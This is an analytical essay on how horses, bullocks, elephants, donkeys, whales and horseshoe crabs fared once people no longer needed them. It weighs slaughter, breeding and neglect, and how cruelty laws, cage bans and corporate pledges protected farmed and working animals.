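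Cheap animals delayed the switch to tractors in the South, but mule numbers there plummeted after the Second World War. Mules are bred from a male donkey and a mare, so when farmers in the Midwest gave up their mares, the South lost one of its main sources of mules. One southern farm journal had insisted that draft animals "had not been man's useful servant for these thousands of years" only to disappear at the order of a machine maker. Until the mules were gone, most people who worked with them seem to have agreed.

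### How many did people kill?

Csorba compared the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, with the number "disappearing" from farms. In 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered 18,700, or 6 per cent of the animals that disappeared. The share reached about 49 per cent in 1956. Slaughter peaked at over 357,000 animals in 1952 and totalled about 3.4 million from 1940 to 1958.

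These percentages overstate the share of departing animals that went to the plants, because Csorba counted as "disappearing" only the net fall in the number of animals from one year to the next. If 900,000 animals died and farmers raised 600,000 colts, Csorba would count 300,000 as disappearing. The 1940 figure of 6 per cent is therefore too high. If farmers still raised about 650,000 colts that year, as they had around 1931, the true share was only about 2 per cent.

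On the other hand, the figures leave out a good deal of killing, because they don't cover plants without federal inspection, horses exported alive or horses that farmers shot at home. Plants also bought horses from the open range, so we can't assume that every animal in an inspected plant had come from a farm.

Comparing the number slaughtered with the number alive is more informative, because births don't distort the result. On Csorba's figures, inspected plants killed about one horse or mule for every 770 on farms in 1940, and one for every 17 in 1952. Killing for pet food had become far more common. Olmstead and Rhode attribute the low 1940 rate to farmers' affection for their horses. Affection probably played a part, but if it was the main reason, it is odd that the rate rose so much in twelve years. Perhaps the plants were offering better prices, or farmers had run out of work for the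 horses.

There are only scattered reports of what happened to horses in the 1920s and 1930s. The Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation, an equestrian campaigning group, says that a dealer named Chappel supplied more than 117,000 animals for the First World War and was left with horses but no buyers when it ended. He turned to selling horse meat from Rockford, Illinois. Ken-L Ration, a canned dog food made from horse meat, became well known from 1922.

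Many of the horses killed in the West were small range horses, known as cayuses, that few people wanted for work. C. L. Harlan, a livestock statistician at the Department of Agriculture, wrote in *The Vanishing "Cayuse"* that several western plants were turning them into chicken feed and dog biscuit. In most western states, local authorities could round up and sell any horse that nobody claimed or paid tax on. One buyer bought more than 3,000 ponies in Utah and Idaho within six months, at about $6 each, according to *Buys Many Ponies for Chicken Feed*. He shipped them to Petaluma, a poultry-farming town in California. *Indian Ponies Fed Chickens* describes the sale there of seventeen carloads of horses that had belonged to the Bannock people of Idaho.

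These reports show that a trade existed, but not how large it was, and they mostly concern horses that tractors had not replaced. They also show what could happen to a horse with no value as a worker and a little value as meat. The Chappel brothers later crossed heavy draft stallions with range mares to breed horses for slaughter. If that business had grown, it could have increased the number of horses again without lengthening their lives.

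### Fewer births or more deaths?

Frame's figures give a rough estimate of how many animals left American farms each year in the 1920s. If farmers raised 1.6 million colts and the total still fell by 0.6 million, 2.2 million animals must have left through death, slaughter or sale. The table shows this calculation for four years, in millions.

| | 1920 | 1922 | 1924 | 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on farms | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
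| Colts born | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fall in the total during the year | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Animals leaving farms | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The bottom row fell, whereas it should have risen if farmers had been getting rid of their horses faster. Births also fell. Between 1920 and 1927 farms lost 4.3 million horses and mules. If farmers had kept raising 1.6 million colts a year, and the same number of animals had left farms as actually did, the loss would have been about 1 million. So fewer births account for more than three-quarters of the decline.

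The birth figures are uncertain. The Department of Agriculture's 1925 tables count about 1.5 million colts at the start of 1924, while Frame's later figures imply 0.9 million. With the higher number, departures would have stayed at roughly 2.2 million a year, which still gives no sign of a mass killing. But the bottom row includes horses that farmers sold to cities, so slaughter could have increased without raising total departures as those sales dwindled.

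The animals' ages also suggest that the decline began with fewer colts being born. The total number of horses and mules peaked in 1918, but the number aged three or older kept rising until 1923, as colts from years with more births grew up. Dinsmore claimed in *Four-Footed Servitors Still Valued on Farm* that only about 1.5 million fewer animals were at work in 1932 than in 1919. He was a lobbyist for horses and wanted the loss to look small, but he was probably right that the number of working animals had fallen much less than the total.

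Over the whole period from 1918 to 1960, breeding matters even more. Nearly every horse alive in 1918 would have died by 1960 however well its owner treated it, so the number could have stayed at 26 million only if farmers had kept breeding replacements. Slaughter mainly determined how early an animal died, and it seems to have become common for farm horses only after about 1945.

Suppose two farmers each own four ten-year-old horses and buy a tractor. One keeps his horses until they die of old age and doesn't breed any more. The other sends all four to a pet-food plant that week. Twenty years later, a census would show that each farm had lost four horses. But the first farmer's horses may have had long and easy retirements, while the second farmer's lost perhaps fifteen years of life each.

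The fall from 26 million to 3 million is therefore poor evidence of how much horses suffered. A horse that is never born does not go hungry or feel fear, though people can disagree, as they did over Salt's pig, about whether it misses anything. A horse already alive when its owner stops needing it can certainly be harmed.

The slow pace of the change probably spared many horses. Tractors took about forty years to replace them, longer than a horse lives, so farmers could let the old ones die and not breed more. If every farmer had bought a tractor in 1918 that could do all the work of a horse, more than 20 million animals would have become surplus at once, many of them young and healthy. Owners would have had to feed them for years for no return or get rid of them.

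### Britain

Engines replaced horses just as thoroughly in British cities. In 1911, horses pulled 77 per cent of the vehicles entering the City of London, but by 1949 they pulled under 1 per cent.

The export trade in horses that Ada Cole campaigned against was still running in 1930. In the year to February 1930, dealers shipped 9,965 horses across the Channel and the North Sea. The minister of agriculture told Parliament that 4,719 of them were meant for immediate slaughter (Hansard, 1930). That figure relied on what shippers told the ministry's inspectors at the port, and some of the other horses may have been slaughtered later. Between July and September 1930, dealers shipped another 1,083 horses for immediate slaughter, nearly all to Holland (Hansard, 1930).

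These were small numbers for a country that had run its streets and farms on horses, and they leave out every horse killed within the country. Some of those went to a slaughterhouse in Acton, the London district where a few cab horses had once retired to the Home of Rest. According to the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Acton*, a government committee inspected the slaughterhouse as part of an inquiry into how horses were transported and killed for meat. The committee was satisfied with the premises and particularly praised the vehicles a local dealer used to bring the horses there by road.

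## How did other animals fare when their use ended?

Tractors took away farmers' reason to feed their horses. A substitute can also remove a reason to kill. Whalers killed whales for lamp oil, so whales should benefit when a better oil is invented. An animal's fate when its use ends should therefore depend on whether people needed it alive and fit, and on who will feed it afterwards. The table sorts five animals by these two factors, with two rows for the donkey because people use it in two ways.

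| Animal | What its users need | Who feeds it if the use ends |
|---|---|---|
| Indian bullock | A fit animal, for years | Its owner, a charity or nobody |
| Timber elephant | A fit animal, for decades | The state or a private owner |
| Donkey, for work | A fit animal, for years | Its owner |
| Donkey, for its skin | A dead animal | Its owner, who may still have work for it |
| Whale | A dead animal | It feeds itself |
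| Horseshoe crab | An animal that is alive on the day of bleeding | It feeds itself |

### Bullocks

Indian farmers used bullocks (castrated bulls) to plough, haul carts and raise water from wells. *Where have all the bullocks gone?* (2018), a Rediff opinion column, cites figures from an agricultural engineering institute in Bhopal showing that draught animals' share of the power on Indian farms fell from 44 per cent in 1971–72 to 4 per cent in 2012–13, as farmers switched to tractors, trucks and pump sets. The column estimates the loss at roughly 50 million male cattle and buffaloes.

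The official censuses are firmer evidence, and they count males and females separately. These figures, in millions, come from *Results of livestock census 2012 and 2019 in India*, a table from IASRI, the country's agricultural statistics institute.

| Cattle | 2012 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous males | 61.95 | 43.94 | −29% |
| Indigenous females | 89.22 | 98.17 | +10% |
| Exotic and crossbred males | 5.97 | 3.46 | −42% |
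| Exotic and crossbred females | 33.76 | 46.95 | +39% |

India lost 20.5 million male cattle in seven years and gained 22.1 million females, which give milk, so the whole herd grew by only 0.8 per cent. The males and females belonged to the same species and often to the same farmers, so their usefulness seems the best explanation for the difference. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, attributes the fall in males to mechanisation and adds that artificial insemination has reduced the need for bulls.

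American farmers who had no use for horses could stop breeding them, but Indian dairy farmers can't avoid male calves so easily, because cows have to calve to give milk. In 2019 India had only about seven male exotic and crossbred cattle for every hundred females. If similar numbers of males and females were born, the average male spent roughly a fourteenth as long in the herd as the average female. The missing males may have died of neglect, gone to slaughter or become strays, and the census totals don't show in what proportions. Fewer births probably explain much less of the decline in male cattle than they did of the decline in horses.

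In India, religion and law complicate what happens to cattle when their use ends. All but a few states ban cow slaughter, and many of these bans also cover bulls and bullocks. According to experts cited by the Indian news site Scroll.in, national rules of May 2017 against slaughtering cows, calves and draught cattle reduced farm incomes and increased the number of strays.

A slaughter ban could lead farmers to abandon old cattle. A farmer who can sell an old bullock to a butcher gets some money towards his next animal. If the law stops the sale, the bullock is worth nothing to him. He may not kill it, and the law provides no money for its feed, so his cheapest choice is to turn it loose. The ban protects the bullock whether or not it is useful, and may well lengthen its life, but a stray can go hungry for years.

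The number of male buffaloes fell by 42 per cent between the two censuses, compared with 30 per cent for male cattle. Most states allow buffalo slaughter, so the bans on cattle slaughter may have kept some male cattle alive. This is weak evidence, since farmers may also have replaced the two animals at different rates.

### Timber elephants

In 1999–2000, 4,075 elephants worked in Myanmar's timber industry, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The FAO expected them to play a vital role "for the foreseeable future". In April 2014 the government banned the export of raw logs. The day before the ban, Campbell (2014) warned in *Burma*, a report for Time, that thousands of working elephants faced a dire future. In 2016 the government stopped all logging for a year.

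When logging stopped for a year in Myanmar, what happened to an elephant depended on who owned it. The Nature Conservancy's *Saving Myanmar's Timber Elephants* (2018) says that state-owned elephants were "unaffected". Gulf News' *Unemployed, the elephants grow restless, and heavier* reports that idle elephants were putting on weight. It also describes the labour code they had worked under since British rule, which included eight-hour days, maternity leave, medical care and retirement at 55. Myanmar's military governments mostly kept to this code while denying people the most basic social protections. One reason handlers gave was that an overworked elephant is very dangerous, which doesn't apply to hens or cab horses.

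Mongabay's *Myanmar ponders what to do with its out of work elephants* (2020) reports that the state enterprise still owned more than 2,900 elephants, and describes one living in retirement with a caretaker and regular visits from a vet. Private owners had more than 2,000 others, which no government budget paid for. Peter Leimgruber, a conservation biologist at the Smithsonian, called their situation "a huge animal welfare crisis coming down the road". Some keepers sold their elephants to tourist camps and temples, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thousands of logging elephants at risk after Myanmar bans timber exports*.

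A separate, much gloomier South China Morning Post article reports that nearly 3,000 state-owned elephants lost their work almost overnight. It says that for lack of money, many ended up with unethical tourism operators, went through cruel training to perform, or had to fend for themselves in the wild. But the state enterprise still owned over 2,900 elephants six years later, so this account probably fits privately owned elephants better. Some state elephants did go into tourism. Save the Elephants' *Travellers attracted to elephant based tourism centres* reports that three logging camps opened to tourists in 2016.

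Myanmar's state-owned and privately owned elephants did the same work and lost it at about the same time, so comparing them is a fairly clean way to see whether it matters who pays for their upkeep. But the reports on private elephants mostly describe fears about what would happen to them, and nobody seems to have counted what did. Most of the accounts also predate the military coup of February 2021.

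Thailand had gone through the same change a generation earlier. After it banned commercial logging in 1989, keepers, who mostly owned their elephants privately, took them to tourist camps or begged with them in city streets. Figures on how many elephants ended up in camps and how many on the streets are poor. In both countries, many elephants were kept only if they could earn money some other way.

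### Donkeys

Donkeys still work, often in the hard conditions recorded in the survey of working animals. But they are also killed for their skins, which Chinese manufacturers boil to make ejiao, a gelatin sold as a health product.

According to an AFP report in Daily Sabah (2025), the ejiao industry is worth $6.8 billion and uses almost 6 million donkeys a year. China's herd fell from 11 million in 1992 to 1.5 million in 2023, though machines must have replaced some of those donkeys too. Buyers turned to Africa, which has about 33 million donkeys. The number killed each year equals more than a sixth of Africa's donkeys, although some of the skins come from elsewhere. Breeders can't respond as chicken farmers did, because a donkey is pregnant for about a year and usually has only one foal.

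The figure of almost 6 million comes from researchers at The Donkey Sanctuary, a British charity. According to Horse & Hound, they used the industry's production figures to calculate how many skins it would need, and they call 5.9 million their most conservative estimate.

The skin trade shows that a high price protects an animal only if its owner loses that money when it dies. The carter in the earlier example spared his horse when a new one was expensive. Suppose a horse costs 200. If he wears out two horses, he earns 400 and spends 400, so he makes nothing. If he looks after one, he earns 280 and spends 200, so he makes 80 and has a reason to look after it. Now suppose a skin buyer will pay 150 for any horse, however worn out. Each horse then costs the carter only 50 in the end, so he makes 300 by wearing out two and 230 by looking after one. Wearing horses out is now more profitable,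 even though a new one still costs 200.

The recorded harms are slaughter and theft rather than harder work. An owner may refuse to sell a donkey he needs for work, but a thief can still take it for its skin. Umeh reports in *Booming Donkey skin trade puts Africa's women, children at risk* that The Donkey Sanctuary found theft had affected 41 per cent of owners. So a donkey can be slaughtered for its skin even when it is worth more to the family that works it than to the skin buyer.

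Several African countries tried to ban or regulate the donkey skin trade on their own. ChinaFile's *Why the African Union Stopped the Donkey Hide Trade with China* says they mostly failed because enforcement was weak and smugglers moved donkeys across borders. On 18 February 2024 the African Union, which represents the continent's governments, adopted a continent-wide ban on killing donkeys for their skins. Welfare campaigners led the push for the ban, but the donkey's usefulness helped their case. ENACT's *Will the African Union's new ban end the gruesome donkey skin trade?* (2024) describes the ban as protecting both donkeys and the communities that depend on them.

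Each member state has to enforce the ban itself. According to MRCVSonline's *African Union calls for urgent action on donkey skin trade*, the African Union's commissioner for agriculture later wrote to governments urging them to make enforcement a priority, which suggests that many had not. It is too early to say whether the ban has worked, and the estimate of 5.9 million that campaigners quoted in 2025 predates it.

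### Whales

Whales did not depend on people for food, so they had nothing to lose when people stopped needing them. In the early nineteenth century, Americans burned sperm whale oil in lighthouses, street lamps and better household lamps. Kerosene later replaced it. The historian Louis Stotz wrote in 1938 that Pennsylvania's petroleum gave "life to the few remaining whales", and this account has been popular with economists since.

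Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, defend a more careful version of the claim that fossil fuels saved the whales. They write for the Breakthrough Institute, which favours new technology as the main remedy for environmental problems. They accept that the sperm whale catch had been falling for two decades before kerosene lamps spread in the 1860s, and attribute much of that decline to competition from coal gas, lard oil and vegetable oils. *Whale blubber and horse manure* argues instead that whales had become harder to find, because whale oil production began to fall about ten years before the whaling fleet reached its largest size. The American Civil War then kept many ships in port. Messinger and Trembath reply that sperm whale numbers had declined only modestly.

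The larger problem is that whaling then grew. Faster ships, powered by fossil fuels, reached southern waters that sailing crews had found hard to reach. Whalers had better harpoons and could process a carcass at sea, and manufacturers found new uses for the oil in margarine, lubricants, cosmetics and paint. According to Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020), whalers killed nearly 30,000 blue whales in the 1930–31 season alone, and more sperm whales in the 1950s than in the first half of the nineteenth century. Richard York, a sociologist at the University of Oregon, also argued that fossil fuels helped to create modern whaling, in a 2017 paper quoted by The New Republic.

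Messinger and Trembath concede this, and also that the peak sperm whale catch was three times as high as the nineteenth century's. But they argue that petroleum companies saved the whales a second time by developing synthetic lubricants. Governments founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to limit the hunt, but catches rose. In 1971, speakers at an American conference on lubricants announced replacements that were as good and as cheap as sperm oil. The United States passed its Marine Mammal Protection Act the next year, and in 1982 the commission agreed to ban commercial whaling worldwide from 1986.

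The order of events suggests that a ban is easier to pass once an industry can manage without the animal, but it doesn't show that substitutes alone would have been enough to protect whales. Another speaker in 1971 said that few of the replacements matched all of sperm oil's qualities, and people could still sell whale meat. Kerosene had removed one reason to kill whales, but manufacturers found others within decades, and a legal ban also covers uses that nobody has thought of yet.

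### Horseshoe crabs

The blood of the Atlantic horseshoe crab clots on contact with endotoxins, bacterial poisons that can cause fever or death if they enter a person's bloodstream. Drug companies use an extract of the blood to test vaccines and other injected medicines. Fishermen catch the crabs, technicians drain up to 30 per cent of each one's blood, and the crabs go back into the sea. The company that bleeds a crab needs it to be alive when it reaches the laboratory, but loses nothing if it dies a week later, unless so many die that crabs become scarce.

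The crab-blood test itself replaced a test on rabbits, in which laboratories injected them with medicines and waited to see whether they developed a fever. American regulators approved the crab test in 1977, and Smithsonian magazine's *Horseshoe Crab Blood Has Long Helped Us Make Safe Medicines* says that very few companies still use rabbits. The switch spared rabbits but harmed crabs. A similar shift has happened between crab species. *Protecting Horseshoe Crabs and Ensuring Responsible Pharmaceutical Practices*, published by CPHI Online, reports that 90 per cent of one industry group's members have stopped using blood from Asian species, which has increased demand for both American crab blood and synthetic tests.

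Scientists in Singapore made the first synthetic version in 1997 by cloning the enzyme that detects the poison. European standards accepted such tests as equivalent in 2020. The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets the standards for American medicines, made them an official option in May 2025. Over the same years, companies bled more and more crabs, according to the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Review of the Interstate Fishery Management Plan* (2025).

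| Year | Crabs collected | Crabs bled | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 480,914 | 412,781 | 68,746 |
| 2018 | 510,407 | 479,142 | 77,459 |
| 2023 | 1,113,644 | 1,038,673 | 178,232 |
| 2024 | 1,073,329 | 1,008,943 | 184,693 |

Drug companies have been slow to change because a medicine that regulators approved with one test needs new evidence before its maker can switch to another. Habit also slows them. Allen Burgenson, who has spent his career on both kinds of test, says that companies offered something better ask, "Who else is using it?" Farmers' slowness to buy tractors gave their horses time to grow old, but each year that drug companies delay means another million bleedings for the crabs.

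By 2026 the synthetic tests had official approval but only part of the market. The drug company Eli Lilly uses them for 80 per cent of its products. When conservation groups surveyed the 50 largest drug companies, 11 reported that they had begun to switch or intended to, and 39 did not answer. Switching the tests done on water looks fairly easy. Revive & Restore, which campaigns for the switch, says in *The Sustainability Scorecard for Endotoxin Testing* that about 80 per cent of the crab extract in large-scale drug manufacturing goes on testing water, so companies could cut most of their use without changing any tests on finished drugs.

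The US Food and Drug Administration has revised its guidance to accommodate synthetic tests, though companies must still verify that the method suits each purpose. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *FDA Endotoxin Testing Update Falls Short for Nonanimal Methods* calls the revision a missed opportunity. In June 2026 six regulators, including the American, European and Japanese agencies, approved one manufacturer's plan to switch several existing products to synthetic tests together, according to *Regulators Approve Post-Approval Change Protocol for Endotoxin Testing* (2026). If other companies can copy that plan, they may avoid much of the paperwork that has held them back.

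Sources disagree about how much bleeding harms the crabs. The commission assumes that 15 per cent of bled crabs die after release, while Revive & Restore says the rate could be as high as 30 per cent. At that rate, about 336,000 crabs would have died in 2024. Researchers at Plymouth State University found that bled crabs were about half as likely as others to come ashore to breed in the following months. Burgenson objects that the researchers kept the crabs in uninsulated barrels for days, whereas companies normally release them within 24 hours.

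The species seems to be coping. The commission estimates that Delaware Bay had 16 million mature females and 40 million mature males in 2022, and that the number of females had risen steadily for a decade. In February 2026, the federal agency NOAA Fisheries (2026) rejected two petitions to list the crab as endangered or threatened. It considers most regional populations stable or growing, but not New York's. The Center for Biological Diversity is suing over the decision. Population estimates don't measure how bleeding affects individual crabs, and scientists know little about what a horseshoe crab can feel.

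Fishermen also use horseshoe crabs as bait for eels and whelks, and landed about 551,000 for this purpose in 2024. By the commission's estimates, a complete switch to synthetic tests would prevent about a quarter of the crab deaths caused by human use, and a substitute for the bait would prevent the rest.

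## What protected animals when usefulness did not?

When logging stopped in Myanmar, the state kept paying for elephants that no longer earned it anything. Whales now depend on a whaling ban that governments agreed in 1982. Law may also explain some of the good treatment that seems to come from self-interest. Butler wrote in 1863 that people treated their horses and cattle "with great kindness", but by then British magistrates had been fining people for cruelty to those animals for forty-one years, so any such kindness may have come from the law rather than, as he thought, from self-interest.

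### The first cruelty law

In early nineteenth-century England a man could beat his own horse much as he liked, because the law treated it as his property. Richard Martin, an Irish member of Parliament, changed this in 1822. *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly beat, abuse, or ill-treat" a horse, mule, donkey, cow, ox or sheep. The fine ran from ten shillings to £5, and those who did not pay could go to prison for up to three months.

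In 1809 William Windham, an opponent of an earlier bill, had asked whom the law should punish when someone abused a horse on the road: the hired man, the owner or the passenger. Martin's Act punished whoever did the beating. This filled a gap in the protection that usefulness gave horses, because a hired driver did not share the owner's interest in the horse, as Gordon later saw among London's cabmen.

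The Act cost most owners nothing, since it set no standard for feed, stabling or hours. An omnibus company could still legally wear out a horse in four years. Parliament appointed nobody to enforce the Act. A witness had to swear a complaint, the prosecution had to begin within ten days, and a magistrate who thought the complaint frivolous could make the witness pay the accused up to twenty shillings. In 1824 Martin and other reformers founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which hired its own inspectors. Most of the people who paid for enforcement had no money at stake in the horses.

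### Rules for pit ponies

The public could not see ponies working in mines as it could see animals in the street, and the ponies waited much longer for rules of their own. Eureka! (2006), a mining-history magazine, dates the first national rules to 1887, when inspectors gained the power to look into the horses' treatment and check whether the roofs were high enough to protect their backs. Parliament passed much stronger rules in 1911, after protests by animal welfare groups.

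The 1911 Act required a mine official to examine every horse each day when it came back from work, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1919). A government inspector's report in The Colliery Guardian (1914) says that a great many mines had to build entirely new stables, separate from the haulage roads and supplied with fresh air. Mine owners needed their ponies and had paid for them, but many did not build such stables until the law required it. The inspector found wilful cruelty very rare. His most common complaint was badly fitting harness, and some mines worked their ponies too many hours a day.

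The Home Secretary told Parliament that eight special inspectors covered about 65,000 ponies in 1,880 mines (Hansard, 1919). By 1927 the number of mines with ponies had fallen to 1,449, and the inspectors visited each an average of 1.74 times a year (Hansard). For eight inspectors, that comes to about 315 visits each, or roughly one every working day. The ordinary mine inspectors also looked out for the horses.

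Ministers thought the system worked. One reported in Hansard (1928) that inspectors had found cause for complaint in about 50 cases that year, none involving actual cruelty, though another member asked why more ponies were dying in Yorkshire than elsewhere. In Hansard (1916), a minister said that the death rate had fallen in 1914 and again in 1915. He considered the returns for 1912, the first under the Act, too incomplete to use, so we can't tell from these figures how much the law itself achieved.

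### Europe's cages

Cruelty laws punish a person who beats an animal for no good reason. They do little for a hen in a wire cage, since nobody hits her and the farmer has a commercial reason for keeping her there. In 1999 the European Union gave egg farmers until the start of 2012 to stop using bare "battery" cages, in which each hen had 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. The "enriched" cages that replaced them provide 750 square centimetres per hen, a perch, a nest and somewhere to scratch.

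Enforcement was uneven. When the deadline came, the European Commission, which checks that countries obey EU laws, opened proceedings against thirteen member states. The EU's top court ruled against Italy and Greece in 2014, more than two years after the ban took effect. Some countries have gone further. European Commission (2021) lists Austria and Luxembourg as having already banned enriched cages too, with bans due to follow in Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia between 2025 and 2030.

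Campaigners then asked for an end to cages and collected 1,397,113 signatures. In 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, covering pigs, calves, rabbits, ducks, geese and quail as well as hens, according to its page *End the Cage Age*. The deadline passed without a proposal, and the organisers went to court. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled, without ordering a ban, that the Commission had failed in its duty by not giving the organisers a new timetable, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) reports.

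By then the Commission had published new dates. It intends to propose rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by mid-2027, but ducks and rabbits are no longer in the plan. The leaked draft on hens, which FarmingUK expected the Commission to present on 9 December, would give existing cage farms twelve years to convert. If the law takes effect in 2028, the last cages could stay in use until 2040. A commercial hen rarely lives to the age of two, so at least seven more generations could spend their lives in cages. Britain has proposed an earlier date, January 2032, but that isn't final either.

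The cost looks small for a change that has taken so long. The draft estimate is about 0.2 euro cents an egg, excluding the cost of ending the killing of male chicks, or 60 cents a year for a hen that lays 300 eggs. If the Commission averaged this over all eggs, including those from the two-thirds of hens already out of cages, the cost for each caged hen would be nearer €1.70. Shoppers would pay about half a per cent more. But a farmer who spent the money alone would lose sales to cheaper rivals, so the draft would also require imported eggs to meet comparable standards.

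### Proposition 12

Many American pig farms keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. In 2018 California's voters passed Proposition 12, which requires at least 24 square feet for each breeding pig, 43 for each veal calf, and cage-free housing for hens. These figures come from *Farm Bill looks to save California, and everyone else, from Prop 12*, published by the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank that opposes the law. The rules apply to meat and eggs sold in California wherever the animals lived, so they affect farmers in Iowa, who had no vote on them. They exempt ground and cooked pork, and farmers may still put sows in crates to give birth and nurse.

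Pork producers challenged the law all the way to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 2023, and the pork rules took full effect in January 2024. Farms that supply California now need a certificate from an accredited certifier. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture estimated that the price of the affected cuts there rose by about 20 per cent in the first months, far more than the rise forecast for European eggs. A shortage of compliant pork while farms were still converting may have caused some of that increase.

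The industry has also tried repeatedly to get Congress to override such state laws. The Save Our Bacon Act is the latest in a series of nearly identical bills, according to Sentient, a news site that covers farming. In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 224 to 200 for a farm bill that included the act, while the Senate's agriculture committee voted 12 to 11 for a version without it (Amundson and Block, 2026).

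On 4 December the chairman of the House agriculture committee still insisted on some form of the override, according to SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026). Two days later Humane World Action Fund announced in *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) that negotiators had left it out. The fund, which campaigned against the override, based its announcement on media reports, and both chambers still had to vote.

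The National Pork Producers Council calls the sow rules arbitrary. According to Sentient, it reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, on this and other matters. An industry would be unlikely to spend money to avoid giving sows room to turn around if the extra room paid for itself. But the fund says more than 5,300 farmers and producers also opposed the override. Some had probably already built larger pens and stood to lose the higher price they could charge. A welfare law that has been in force for a while can gain defenders who have their own money at stake.

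Opponents have had mixed results in court:

- **Pork in California.** A judge dismissed most of the claims that a Missouri pork company, Triumph Foods, had brought against Proposition 12, but let the case continue, according to Neeley (2026), in *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*.
- **Eggs in California.** The federal government is suing over the state's egg rules. A judge refused to dismiss the suit but allowed California to appeal, Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* reports.
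- **Eggs in Michigan.** Another judge threw out a similar federal suit because the government had no standing to bring it. She did not decide whether the state's ban on selling eggs from caged hens conflicts with federal law, as Arney (2026), in *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg law*, explains.
- **Eggs in Arizona.** A state judge struck down the cage-free rule on 2 November, rejecting the agriculture department's claim to broad authority, according to Fischer (2026), in *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*.

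### Company pledges

Campaigners can also press the companies that buy eggs. American animal groups began doing this widely in about 2015, and most big supermarket and restaurant chains promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by 2025. McDonald's met its pledge early in its American restaurants, but Walmart and several other grocers missed their deadlines. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about a tenth in 2015 to a little over 40 per cent in 2025, but meeting the pledges would have required around 70 per cent. Part of the rise was due to state laws, since California, Massachusetts and others banned the sale of eggs from caged hens over the same years.

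Pledges on meat chickens have gone much worse. More than 200 companies in the United States promised to buy slower-growing breeds and give the birds more room by 2024 or 2026, but very few have changed breeds. In late 2025, KFC, Nando's and other chains in Britain dropped their promise to change breeds. Dutch supermarkets, however, have sold only slower-growing birds as fresh chicken since 2023.

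The egg pledges did better, perhaps partly because state laws backed them and shoppers can easily picture a cage, while few know how fast a chicken grows. Cost alone doesn't explain the difference, since giving up cages may well add more to a farmer's costs than raising slower-growing chickens would.

### Horses that no longer work

Because of riding, the United States had about 5.3 million equines by 1999, well above the low point of 1960. The American Horse Council, an industry body, estimated that there were roughly 6.6 million horses in 2023, but the two counts use different methods, so comparing them is not a reliable way to judge the trend since 1999. Most of these horses are ridden for pleasure or sport, or do no work. Their owners enjoy them, which is a kind of use, but most owners spend thousands of dollars a year on an animal that brings in no money.

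Owners may run out of money to keep a horse or lose interest in it. Until 2007 American slaughterhouses killed about 100,000 horses a year and sold most of the meat abroad. The last plants closed that year, after Texas and Illinois banned the trade and Congress stopped paying for inspections. Dealers then sent the horses to Canada and Mexico for slaughter. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2011 that nearly 138,000 were sent in 2010, about as many as before the closures.

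Neither side in the debate over reopening the plants expects an old horse to earn its upkeep. Supporters argue that slaughter lets owners sell unwanted horses, and that a poor owner who can't sell a horse may let it starve or turn it loose, as Indian farmers do with old bullocks. The same report contains some evidence for this. Colorado's investigations of horse neglect and abuse rose from 975 in 2005 to 1,588 in 2009, though a recession began in those years, and owners who had lost their jobs might have neglected their horses anyway. Opponents answer that the ban moved the killing farther away, so horses now suffer long journeys, and that Congress should stop the exports too. Exports have since dropped to around 20,000 a year, partly because the EU stopped buying Mexican horsemeat.

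In 1971 Congress protected wild horses, which hardly anyone used except as meat. It made it a crime to capture or kill them on most federal land, and called them "living symbols of the historic and pioneer spirit of the West". The government now keeps, at public expense, more than 60,000 horses and donkeys that it has removed from the range.

### Did usefulness win them sympathy?

The simplest explanation is that some people cared about animals for their own sake and persuaded the rest. Usefulness may also have helped indirectly, because people who worked beside horses every day may have come to pity them. The wording of the 1971 law fits this idea, since the nation's affection for wild horses came from the work that other horses had done.

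The order in which the laws came gives us some way of telling these explanations apart.

| Animals | Law | Use at the time | Who saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses, cattle, sheep | Britain, 1822 | Essential | Anyone in the street |
| Dogs and bulls | Britain, 1835 | Guarding, breeding, sport | Anyone in the street |
| Pit ponies | Britain, 1887 and 1911 | Essential | Miners |
| Wild horses | United States, 1971 | Almost none | Some westerners |
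| Caged hens | European Union, 1999 | Essential | Farm workers |

The first law covered the animals that people used most. It left out dogs, which should have come first if affection alone had decided the matter. Magistrates also held that it did not cover bulls, so the UK Parliament's *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1835 added both animals by name. Reformers had begun with bulls, through failed bills against bull-baiting in 1800 and 1802. They already sympathized with an animal that people tormented for fun, but Parliament was more willing to protect the animals that pulled carriages.

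Members of Parliament may have had reasons other than pity. Martin's Act mostly affected drovers and carters and did not restrict gentlemen's hunting. Critics had made the same complaint about the 1809 bill. The Legislative Council and Assembly of Canada justified an 1857 law on the grounds that cruelty demoralised the people and endangered their lives and property. A legislator worried about disorder or a bolting horse would also have started with the animals in the street, whether or not he pitied them.

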